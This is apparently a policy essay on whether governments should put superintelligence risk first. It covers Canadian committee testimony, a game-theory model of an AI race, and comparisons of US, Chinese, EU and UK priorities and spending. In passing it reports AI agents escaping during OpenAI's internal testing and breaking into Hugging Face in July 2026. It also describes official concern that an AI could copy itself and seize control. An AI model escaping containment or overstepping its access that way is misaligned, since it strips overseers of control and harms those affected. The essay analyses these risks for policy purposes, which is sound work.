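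The five-year deadline is the most disputed step. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI an even chance of being able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened a lot since then. The argument is now mostly about whether AI will soon do AI research well enough to speed up its own development. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November 2026, sums up the two sides. The writer Ramez Naam doubts this will happen soon, because AI automates only short pieces of the research and each gain in ability adds less speed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. That guess covers one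 company and rests partly on unpublished data, though the people who made it have seen that data.

The case for putting AI first this year depends on the danger being close. If it were fifteen years away, a government could deal with a more pressing crisis now and come back to AI, though the danger would still deserve early work if it were severe and slow to prevent.

History supports Krueger's point that international action takes time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came 22 years after the Baruch Plan of 1946. If superintelligence is five years away, a treaty that takes that long would come too late. That is presumably why Krueger wants something quicker and blunter. In the question period, he said the most robust method would be to stop making the chips and stop maintaining the factories that produce them (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy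 and Ethics*).

Controlling chips might work for some years because, as Aguirre explained, essentially one company builds them, using machines from one other company and designs from a handful. But the chips already in data centres would keep running, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so controls would delay the danger without ending it. Krueger's allies on the panel weren't asking for quite the same thing. Tegmark said that he was "not talking about a pause on AI at all" and wanted safety trials before companies could sell their products, as with medicines.

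Even if every step is true, the conclusion depends on two more premises that Krueger didn't defend. One is that AI matters more than anything else a foreign ministry deals with. The other is that each country's effort makes enough difference to justify giving up other aims, which is much easier to believe of the United States than of Canada.

| Premise | How well it stands | Supports "a high priority"? | Needed for "first"? |
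|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are building superintelligence | Well | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to make it safe | Well for today's methods; the forecast is uncertain | Yes | Yes, including the forecast |
| It is about five years away | Disputed | Yes, but a later date would do | Yes |
| International action takes time | Well | Yes | Yes |
| Chip production makes stopping possible | Plausible for some years | Not needed, since preparation would still help | Yes |
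| AI outranks other foreign policy problems | Not argued | Not needed | Yes |
| Each nation's effort matters enough | Not argued | Partly | Yes |

### If AI spreads like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, reject the view of AI that Krueger's case rests on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. Narayanan explained the reasoning to Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expects the effects to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between a more capable model and a changed economy. He also called existential threats a valid worry and was glad that people were researching them.

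Real bottlenecks slow the adoption of AI, but they delay some dangers more than others. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, and delays like this are a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that a developer could lose control of its own system. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents did not depend on wide adoption, because it began inside one developer's test environment.

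Narayanan has also said what would make his view fail. In a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doesn't think this is close. He noted that the highest level on a chart of automation at Anthropic was still at zero, and predicted that people would remain essential for the parts of the work that nobody can write down as a task. He thinks this human bottleneck is necessary for staying in control. Full recursive self-improvement could remove it, so he suggests that regulators would do better to target that process than superintelligence or computing power.

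Tegmark asked the Canadian committee for almost the same thing, according to openparliament.ca. He wanted governments to ban AI that builds better AI, which he compared to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The two men disagree about nearly all the reasoning behind this proposal, including how soon the danger might come. An official who can't decide between them could still work on a rule against fully automated AI development.

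Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go, which the superintelligence debate tends to conflate. The distinction applies well to Krueger's argument, because someone who accepts the direction but doubts the speed has good reason to give AI a high priority, but to put it first would also need to expect progress at close to the speed Krueger does.

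### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics think warnings of extinction do damage even if they are sincere. A witness on an earlier Canadian AI bill told MPs that such warnings divert attention from surveillance, misinformation and unfair markets, and that anyone who repeats them is "buying into industry's gaslighting" (openparliament.ca). Patriquin's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* quotes a similar complaint from within industry. Janssen, an executive at the Canadian company AltaML, said in 2023 that the focus on existential risk draws effort away from finding solutions.

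Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three online survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

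This is good evidence against the objection as a claim about public opinion, but weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, while a minister with one hour for AI has to choose a subject, and nobody has run an experiment on ministers. The objection therefore has little force against calling AI a high priority, but more against putting extinction first, since that would determine how the minister spends the hour.

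Tegmark proposed pursuing both aims with one law. He would begin with child safety, which has broad political support, and require companies to prove that a chatbot does more good than harm before selling it to children. Legislators could then add other tests, such as whether the product can teach terrorists to make biological weapons. He told the committee that such a law would also protect Canada against loss of control. This overstates the protection, because a rule about products applies only when a company wants to sell something, and OpenAI's agents escaped during internal training and testing. A government that wants to cover both dangers needs rules for what developers do before they have a product.

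### War, coercion and climate change

A foreign minister may accept all the warnings about AI and still have more urgent problems. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and shares many of Krueger's fears, conceded to the ethics committee that the world faces a "polycrisis", according to openparliament.ca. Canada's most obvious problem other than AI is the United States, which Abdelhaq Sari, a government MP, described as "increasingly hostile" at Solomon's hearing. Four months later, the US government's order to Anthropic cut off users in allied countries.

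One reply is that the problem causing harm soonest may not be the one with the nearest deadline. Climate change does damage now, but it already has treaties, ministries and yearly negotiations, so one more diplomat would probably change less there than in AI. The threats also overlap. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence would make war more likely, so an official who works on the race is also working on the danger of war.

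But the claim still doesn't hold for "every nation". A country under invasion can't put AI first, because it might not exist as a state in five years, whatever happens to AI. Coercion by an ally can limit what even a country at peace can do about AI, as Canada would find if it asked Washington for a slowdown during a trade dispute. For such a country, it makes sense to read "first" as the first thing it asks for when it has a choice, rather than the first thing it spends money on.

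Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a more hopeful version of the objection, arguing that AI is more likely to protect humanity from other threats than to destroy it. The same systems that could design a deadly virus might also produce a universal vaccine, and restricting AI could leave people without tools against climate change or an asteroid.

Aguirre answers that people can have most of these benefits from "tool AI", meaning systems built for a particular purpose, such as detecting cancer or predicting how proteins fold. Tegmark cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for proteins, which has helped drug researchers and earned its developers a Nobel Prize. One success in biology doesn't prove that narrow tools would do as well everywhere. General-purpose models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, so a halt would mean giving up real benefits.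 The objection counts against halting all advanced AI, but much less against a rule that stops only the systems nobody could control.

### Handing the lead to China

Krueger told the committee that Americans' main argument against stopping is now that China will build superintelligence if they don't. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a halt by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues quote this as the standard reason for thinking a moratorium impossible. Each state might prefer that everybody stopped, but each gains by continuing, regardless of what the other does.

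Canada has no frontier AI developer, so its own restraint would give China no advantage. The objection that slowing down helps China still matters to Canada, because it would be asking its closest ally, the United States, to slow down, and the United States will raise that objection.

Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical game to check whether the answer is right. It has two players, a front-runner and a laggard, and each makes a single choice between racing and stopping. The outcomes have these values:

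- A state that wins safely, by getting superintelligence first and keeping control of it, scores 1.
- If the rival wins safely, the losing state scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and the loser scores 0.
- If the winner loses control, both states score −*C*, where *C* is the cost of the catastrophe.

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. One that stops racing takes every precaution and avoids that risk, and it may still reach superintelligence first, though more slowly.

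Suppose the two states are level and the winner takes everything. If both stop, each has a half chance of an eventual safe win, worth 0.5. If one breaks the agreement and races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That is about 0.57 when *C* is 1, so the state does better by racing, and about 0.45 when *C* is 2, so it does better by keeping the agreement. The two choices are equal when *C* is about 1.6.

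If the rival is already racing, a state that stops has about an 18 per cent chance of winning and will stop only if *C* is above about 8.9. The table gives the same two thresholds for other cases, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| Situation | Stops if the rival stops, when *C* is above | Stops even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
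| Level, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, winner takes everything, more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Front-runner with a 90% chance of winning | Always stops | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

For level rivals in the top row, both states race when *C* is below 1.6, and the standard objection is correct. When *C* is above 8.9, both stop without an agreement. Between those values, either result is stable, because each state stops if it trusts the other to stop and races if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, call this a "trust dilemma". They think the United States and China are in one and could get out of it with even imperfect ways of checking on each other.

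When one country has a large lead, with the odds at 90 to 10 and *C* between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader stops because it has little to gain from hurrying, but the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance. A large lead therefore brings about a moratorium only if the country behind fears the catastrophe.

The result then depends on *C*, which the paper doesn't estimate. When the winner takes everything, *C* measures how far catastrophe falls below total defeat, relative to how far victory rises above it. A leader who thinks that defeat by China would be as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero and will race against an equal rival. A leader who thinks extinction is ten times as far below defeat as victory is above it will stop even if the rival doesn't. The game can't be used to determine which leader is right, but it shows that the claim "each side always gains by racing" depends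 on how leaders value these outcomes and doesn't follow from strategy alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of *C* are rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. This is their weakest evidence, because polls don't show what a president fears and most of the official steps they list date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues describe a later American government that wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

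The model is also much simpler than the world, as its authors acknowledge. Countries can choose more than once, and they can slow down without stopping. Neither side knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Leaders face elections, and a state that loses the race might carry on and cause the catastrophe later. More than two players would probably make stopping harder. The authors chose the 15 per cent figure based on surveys. At 5 per cent, evenly matched rivals would keep to a joint halt only if *C* were at least about 2.9, so people who think the risk is small have more reason to race.

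The game assumes that a state that stops can later build superintelligence with no risk. But if Krueger is right that no investment will make it safe in the foreseeable future, the halt would have to last indefinitely, and no state would get the benefit of building it. The paper doesn't show whether states would keep to such a ban. It also isn't independent support for the case made at the hearing, since Aguirre co-wrote it.

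### What a race would put at risk

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues set the payoffs aside and ask what could go wrong for a country that races. The most obvious danger is that it loses, since at most one side can win and it may not be the United States.

The next risk is war. A race would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might be tempted to let a machine decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system shows. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and both be willing to fight. A state that saw its rival's systems improving explosively might attack before the gap became permanent. The authors have doubts about this last scenario, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard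 to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They are more worried about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

The unprecedented danger is that both sides lose control to the AI. Racing takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes joint work harder. It also makes the outcome depend on the least careful developer, since one reckless project is enough to cause a loss of control. A 2020 study counted 72 projects aiming at general AI in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

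Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in 2024 on the grounds that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China does nothing as it falls behind and the United States chooses to slow down once it is ahead. Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to defeat every foreign army could also overpower the courts and legislature of the country that built it.

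Rendall and colleagues see little sign in Chinese leaders' public statements or actions that China is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States created and spread almost all of the story that it is. They also note that Washington has loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed the race was a matter of survival. Public conduct is limited evidence about a secret programme, and Wu's plan for Alibaba suggests that China may be racing. But if it isn't yet, announcing a race could well prompt it to start.

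Their own proposals are modest. They want Chinese experts to join the existing international meetings on AI safety, and every country to share what it learns about keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing makes sense even between enemies. This supports making AI a high priority in foreign policy, but it doesn't require the halt that Krueger wants. Many politicians who sympathise with a halt doubt that they can get one. In a debate that Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reproduces, a member of Britain's House of Lords called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate under President Trump.

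### When the companies ask for a slower pace

Heads of AI companies have complicated the argument by asking for help to slow down. Aguirre told the committee that two of them had said at Davos in January 2026 that they wanted to slow down but couldn't, because their competitors would keep going. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

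Supporters of a halt treat such statements as admissions of danger. Aguirre said that no industry had ever built something while publicly admitting how dangerous it was, and concluded that only governments could end the race. Krueger believes that the executives are frightened by what they expect to build within a few years, and that they also want the money. He rejected the charge that talk of extinction is a publicity stunt, since researchers had the same fears decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

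Opponents cite the same statements as evidence of self-interest. In November, Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can pay for assessments and testers that a smaller one can't afford, and a slower pace helps whichever company is ahead.

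The executives' positions give each side less support than it claims. Amodei opposes a general pause, so he isn't endorsing Krueger's plan, and a three-month wait is very different from closing the chip factories. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. An official can judge the charge of regulatory capture by checking whether the draft imposes duties only on the largest developers, has an independent body do the testing, and lets the government use its blocking power against the company that proposed it.

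## Reading a government's real priorities

Pressing other governments to act on AI is worthwhile only if some of them are open to persuasion, so an official needs to know how seriously they already take the danger. Few governments publish a ranking of their priorities, and a published ranking might be mostly for show, but an outsider can look for evidence in four places.

| Evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
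|---|---|---|
| Strategy and threat documents | Whether AI has its own entry, how high it comes, and whether the authors describe a danger or an advantage | The order may reflect politics or a short time frame, and a secret version may differ |
| Budgets | Money for testing and controlling AI, compared with money for other dangers and for promoting AI | Some protection is cheap, and departments label their spending differently |
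| Leaders' time and words | Who reports to the head of government about AI, and what the leader asks them to do | Speeches cost little, and leaders fit them to the audience |
| Sacrifices | Lost sales, slower military projects, or quarrels with industry and allies that the government accepts | The sacrifice may serve some other aim |

A government's sacrifices are usually the best evidence of its priorities, because a government that gives up something it wants must care about what it gets in return. A country with no frontier AI developer loses little by supporting a ban on superintelligence, so its support is weaker evidence of concern than American support would be.

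Governments give speeches, set budgets and create task forces on AI whether they see it as a contest to win or a danger to contain. A prime minister who spends a week on AI may spend it courting investors in data centres. Strong interest in AI is therefore not enough to show that a government worries about losing control of it.

### What American documents put first

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) promises to choose between aims because "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". It names five core foreign policy interests, one of which is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should lead the world. It also describes AI as a military technology that deserves research money, a reason to produce more energy and something to sell to the Gulf states. It never treats AI as a danger.

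The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) came closer to calling AI a danger in its March Annual Threat Assessment. The agencies' top concerns for the American homeland are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI has an entry in the next chapter, which takes up little more than a page in a document of over thirty. Most of the entry is about keeping ahead of China, which the agencies believe wants to take first place by 2030. But they also write that it is essential for people to keep control of the machines, and that the risks of AI autonomy need careful engineering before anyone deploys such systems widely. They don't explain how control might fail or estimate how likely that is.

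Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, used stronger words when she presented the assessment to the Senate. She spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). This comes close to describing loss of control, although she gave it one sentence, well after drug cartels, terrorism, missiles and cyber attacks.

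AI's low position in the assessment is limited evidence that the government considers its risks minor. Gabbard told the senators that the assessment follows the order of priorities in the president's strategy, so the order is partly a political choice. The agencies also concentrate on the next year, so they give less weight to dangers they expect later, though their missile forecasts extend to 2035. And they have no entry for pandemics, on which the United States spends billions of dollars a year, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a government is indifferent.

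The contents change with politics too. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that AI is far more prominent in the new edition than in those of 2024 and 2025, but that its role in disinformation and election interference has almost vanished. Intelligence leaders had discussed both at length in 2024. Between then and the new edition, the Trump administration dismantled government efforts against misinformation. It seems unlikely that the threat itself shrank so much in two years.

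The agencies stopped collecting information for the assessment on 14 March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August, after the break-in. In it, the administration says that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It wants the country to be ready for such a change, but adds that this "cannot mean halting technological progress". It plans for the country to lead, because the leading country is less likely to be surprised by a breakthrough.

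That is a reasonable way to guard against a rival's breakthrough. It offers much less protection against an accident in an American laboratory, because the country with the most advanced systems is also the most likely place for one to go wrong. The administration's list of threats to the homeland that technology should help counter includes missiles, cyber attacks and biological weapons, but not AI systems acting on their own.

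In the same strategy, however, the White House accepts that mutual restraint can sometimes serve American interests, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space. It also wants regular assessments of new technologies to identify where restraint would help. AI isn't one of the examples, but a foreign government that wants limits on AI could cite that principle to Washington.

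### Trump's statements and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has given AI a lot of attention and has treated it almost entirely as a contest. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025) reported that the administration's AI website described "a race to achieve global dominance", which Trump promised to win.

In September 2026, Trump rejected calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for more government oversight of AI. According to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, he wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Amodei had just warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

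Two weeks later Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that they had signed an accord with him that includes internal and external reviews of their technology. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

The arrangement looks like one for a top priority, since few subjects get a team this senior that reports to the president. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, leads it, and the other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

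The group's name is misleading, however. Trump has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", so the name doesn't show that he worries about systems that far exceed people. He said the group's purpose was to keep America in the lead and to protect and improve the lives of Americans. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027.

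Trump has not said what powers the group will have. In The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Clayton says he expects oversight to develop through discussion, as American financial regulators worked out risk models with the industry. He also plans to review existing law and consider what Congress might do. But he mainly argues that speed is itself a form of safety, because "the risk of not being first is high."

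Within three weeks, the president went from calling the danger a hoax to ordering a report on it. An official in another country shouldn't rely heavily on either statement.

### What Washington has been willing to give up

The administration has mostly avoided measures that would burden American AI companies. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made it national policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector." In an annotated copy of the order, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that companies building the equivalent of cyber weapons could choose whether to work with the government before releasing them (CNAS 2026). He argued that this leaves national security to the goodwill of a few firms.

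It hasn't slowed the armed forces' use of AI either. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House celebrates agreements made in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified military networks. The Pentagon may have done the careful engineering that the intelligence agencies had asked for two months earlier, but outsiders can see no sign that it slowed down to do so.

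The clearest exception is the June order that made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models. The order cost an American company sales, so it is evidence that Washington takes misuse and foreign access seriously. It is only weak evidence of concern about loss of control, because it restricted who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to change how it built them.

The US government doesn't put even winning the AI contest above all its other aims. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that cuts to research funding and visas would make the United States less competitive in AI for years. A government that put AI first would probably have exempted AI researchers from its immigration policy. Ending mass migration is the first priority listed in the strategy, and the government has acted accordingly.

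### China writes more about the danger

Chinese leaders also want to lead in AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach over 90 per cent adoption by then.

Chinese authorities have been more willing than the White House to acknowledge in writing that people could lose control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, does not rule out that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Two months earlier, the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call appeared in the national security section of a large reform plan, in the same paragraph as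 disaster relief and biosecurity. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems.

Foreign readers can easily misjudge Chinese texts on AI, because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A promise of AI *anquan* may be about preventing hacking, censoring content or keeping a system under human control. The framework is guidance with no legal force of its own. In its May 2025 white paper on national security, the government treats political security, which above all means the Party's hold on power, as the foundation of the whole system.

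China's rules on generative AI show that Beijing accepts slower progress in return for political control. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to keep the output in line with "core socialist values", and if the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment. These requirements take developers time and money. But the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered an escape like the one at OpenAI.

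Spending is harder to compare. In January 2025, Chinese state investors set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly US$8 billion). The following month, China presented its counterpart to the British and American AI institutes. It is a network of existing universities and research centres, so its costs are spread across their budgets. Outsiders can see that Beijing spends heavily on competing in AI, but they can't tell how much it spends on addressing the risks.

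### The European Union has written it into law

The European Union has gone further than either power in making developers responsible for the danger. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a duty that took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply lists four such risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

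Most of the companies the law affects are American, so Europe is sacrificing less than it appears to. It still gives up some early access to new products and risks a quarrel with its main ally. In its 2025 strategy, the White House told Europeans to abandon their "failed focus on regulatory suffocation". The Commission yielded in part in November 2025, when it proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but left the duties on the most capable models in place. This suggests that the Commission ranks the severe risks above at least some of the everyday ones, or that it thought European companies would gain less from relaxing rules that few of them have to follow.

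Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has shifted her emphasis from AI's risks to competition and investment. In September 2023, she quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she said the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The Commission's AI Office, which both enforces the EU's AI rules and promotes the industry, had about 125 staff in 2025.

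AI is also much less prominent in the European Union's emergency planning. Its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 concentrates on armed aggression, sabotage and cyber attacks, natural disasters and pandemics. So the EU expects developers to prevent loss of control over AI, and has done much less to prepare in case they fail.

### Comparing the money

The United States and Britain publish enough figures for a rough comparison. The nuclear weapons figures are estimates for 2024 by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which opposes such weapons but uses a similar method for each country. The other figures come from Congress's appropriations, the Pentagon's budget request, the British Treasury's 2025 spending review and British government announcements.

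| Purpose | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety body | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 | About £66 million a year, 2025 |
| Nuclear weapons | $56.8 billion, 2024 | $10.4 billion (about £8 billion), 2024 |
| Pandemics and other biological threats | About $2.8 billion in fiscal year 2024 for developing, buying and storing drugs, vaccines and equipment | £1 billion over several years for a centre on animal diseases, announced in 2025 |
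| Promoting or adopting AI | $1.8 billion requested for the Pentagon's AI work in fiscal year 2024 | £2 billion over about four years for the government's AI action plan |

On these figures, the United States spent more than 5,000 times as much on nuclear weapons as on its AI safety body, and Britain about 120 times as much. The British institute also receives around eight times as much as the American one did, though Britain's economy is far smaller. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "Safety" from its name. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name four months earlier, so a new name alone is poor evidence of a government's priorities.

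The American sum is about 0.00003 per cent of GDP and the British sum about 0.002 per cent, both far below the 1 per cent or more that is optimal in most cases under Jones's model.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in concern. A nuclear force needs submarines, missiles and crews, whereas a testing institute mainly needs skilled staff and computing power, and AI companies often give it access to their models. The institute might be unable to spend double its budget well if there aren't enough qualified people to hire. Governments also leave much of the cost of AI safety to the companies, which they can't do with a nuclear deterrent.

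The categories also don't match. The American biological programmes prepare for chemical and radiological attacks as well. The British centre deals mainly with livestock, though some animal diseases spread to people, and its figure leaves out the rest of Britain's pandemic spending. American research agencies and national laboratories do AI safety work that doesn't appear in the American institute's budget, and both countries' institutes spend part of their money on misuse and ordinary security. The Pentagon's figure is a request, and the British promotion money is planned over several years. The comparison can therefore support claims about orders of magnitude, but not a ratio as precise as Britain caring eight times as much as the United States.

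The gap between spending on safety and spending on promotion is more informative, because both go to the same technology. Britain's action plan costs about £500 million a year if spread evenly, seven or eight times as much as its institute. In the United States, the Pentagon's request alone is 180 times the safety body's budget. Neither government could explain so large a gap by doubting that AI will be powerful, since both are paying to make it powerful.

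### What experts and the public rank

A survey of people outside government shows how much AI's ranking among global risks depends on the time frame. More than 1,300 experts and leaders surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th out of 33 risks by severity over the next two years, but fifth over the next ten. The Forum notes that no other risk rises so far between the two lists, and suggests that respondents either think the danger is still distant or count it as part of other risks, such as war and misinformation.

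This result helps to explain why AI ranks low in official documents. Annual budgets and intelligence assessments that look one year ahead are much closer in time frame to the survey's two-year list than to its ten-year one. The same experts could sincerely advise a minister to ignore AI in this year's budget and to treat it as one of the main problems of the decade. If protection takes years to build, ignoring AI in every annual budget would leave the country unprepared for the problems expected later in the decade.

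Fifth place still doesn't measure existential risk, because the category includes AI's effects on jobs and society as well as on security, and respondents rate severity but not probability. War between states ranks fifth over two years but drops out of the top ten over ten years, while pollution stays in. Hardly any defence ministry would conclude that it should worry more about pollution than war, so the survey is better evidence of what worries its respondents than of how governments should spend their money.

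Members of the public can support action on AI and still rank it low. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked more than 2,000 American adults about the extinction statement, and a majority supported it. When it asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and only 4 per cent chose AI. The survey took place before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers, and opinion may have changed a good deal since. Even so, a politician who cites support for action hasn't shown that voters put AI first.

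António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has gone further than most national leaders by naming runaway AI as one of three existential threats. His list carries moral weight and can help a small state get AI onto an agenda. But it doesn't commit any government to spending money, and Guterres can't make one do so.

### How far resources follow the concern

Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels have all written that people must keep control of AI. The European Union has done the most to turn that concern into law, and Britain has paid for an institute that can test the most capable models. In the United States, the concern appears in a few sentences of documents about winning the AI race, and money, senior staff and the president's attention have gone mainly to that race. Beijing states the concern more explicitly, but its most burdensome rules protect the Party from what AI might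 write.

Part of this mismatch may be due to delay, because governments set most of these budgets before the summer of 2026, while the danger was still easier to dismiss as theoretical. Clayton's report will be a good test of whether Washington's priorities have changed. If it proposes compulsory checks on models that companies use internally, or hundreds of millions of dollars for the government's own testers, the administration will have begun to treat AI as a danger to contain. If it offers faster permits for data centres and another voluntary accord, foreign officials should assume that the contest still takes priority.

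## Choosing a strategy for a middle power

If the United States and China keep treating AI mainly as a contest, other countries will face the consequences too. If a company lost control of an AI model in a Californian data centre, the model could harm people in Oslo or Ottawa as badly as people in San Francisco, but Norway and Canada can't inspect it, change its training or order the company to shut it down. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models will by default take on all of AI's risks and miss most of its benefits.

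A middle power's influence therefore comes from things that the superpowers and their companies need or want.

| Source of influence | Middle powers that hold it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply chain | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Germany | The superpowers can build replacements, and a refusal to sell also hurts the seller |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Norway, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Canada | Companies will go elsewhere if building takes too long |
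| Minerals | Australia, Canada | China does most of the refining |
| Research talent | UK, Canada | Researchers can move to American companies |
| Market access | European Union, Japan | Companies can withhold products, and Washington can retaliate |
| Evaluation expertise | UK | Testers need developers to give them access |
| Investment money | Norway, UAE | Shareholders can't overrule the American government |
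| Diplomatic standing | Canada, Norway, France, UK | It works only on governments willing to listen |

The chip supply chain is the strongest of these. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American controls on chip exports can't succeed without those five, which hold key chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

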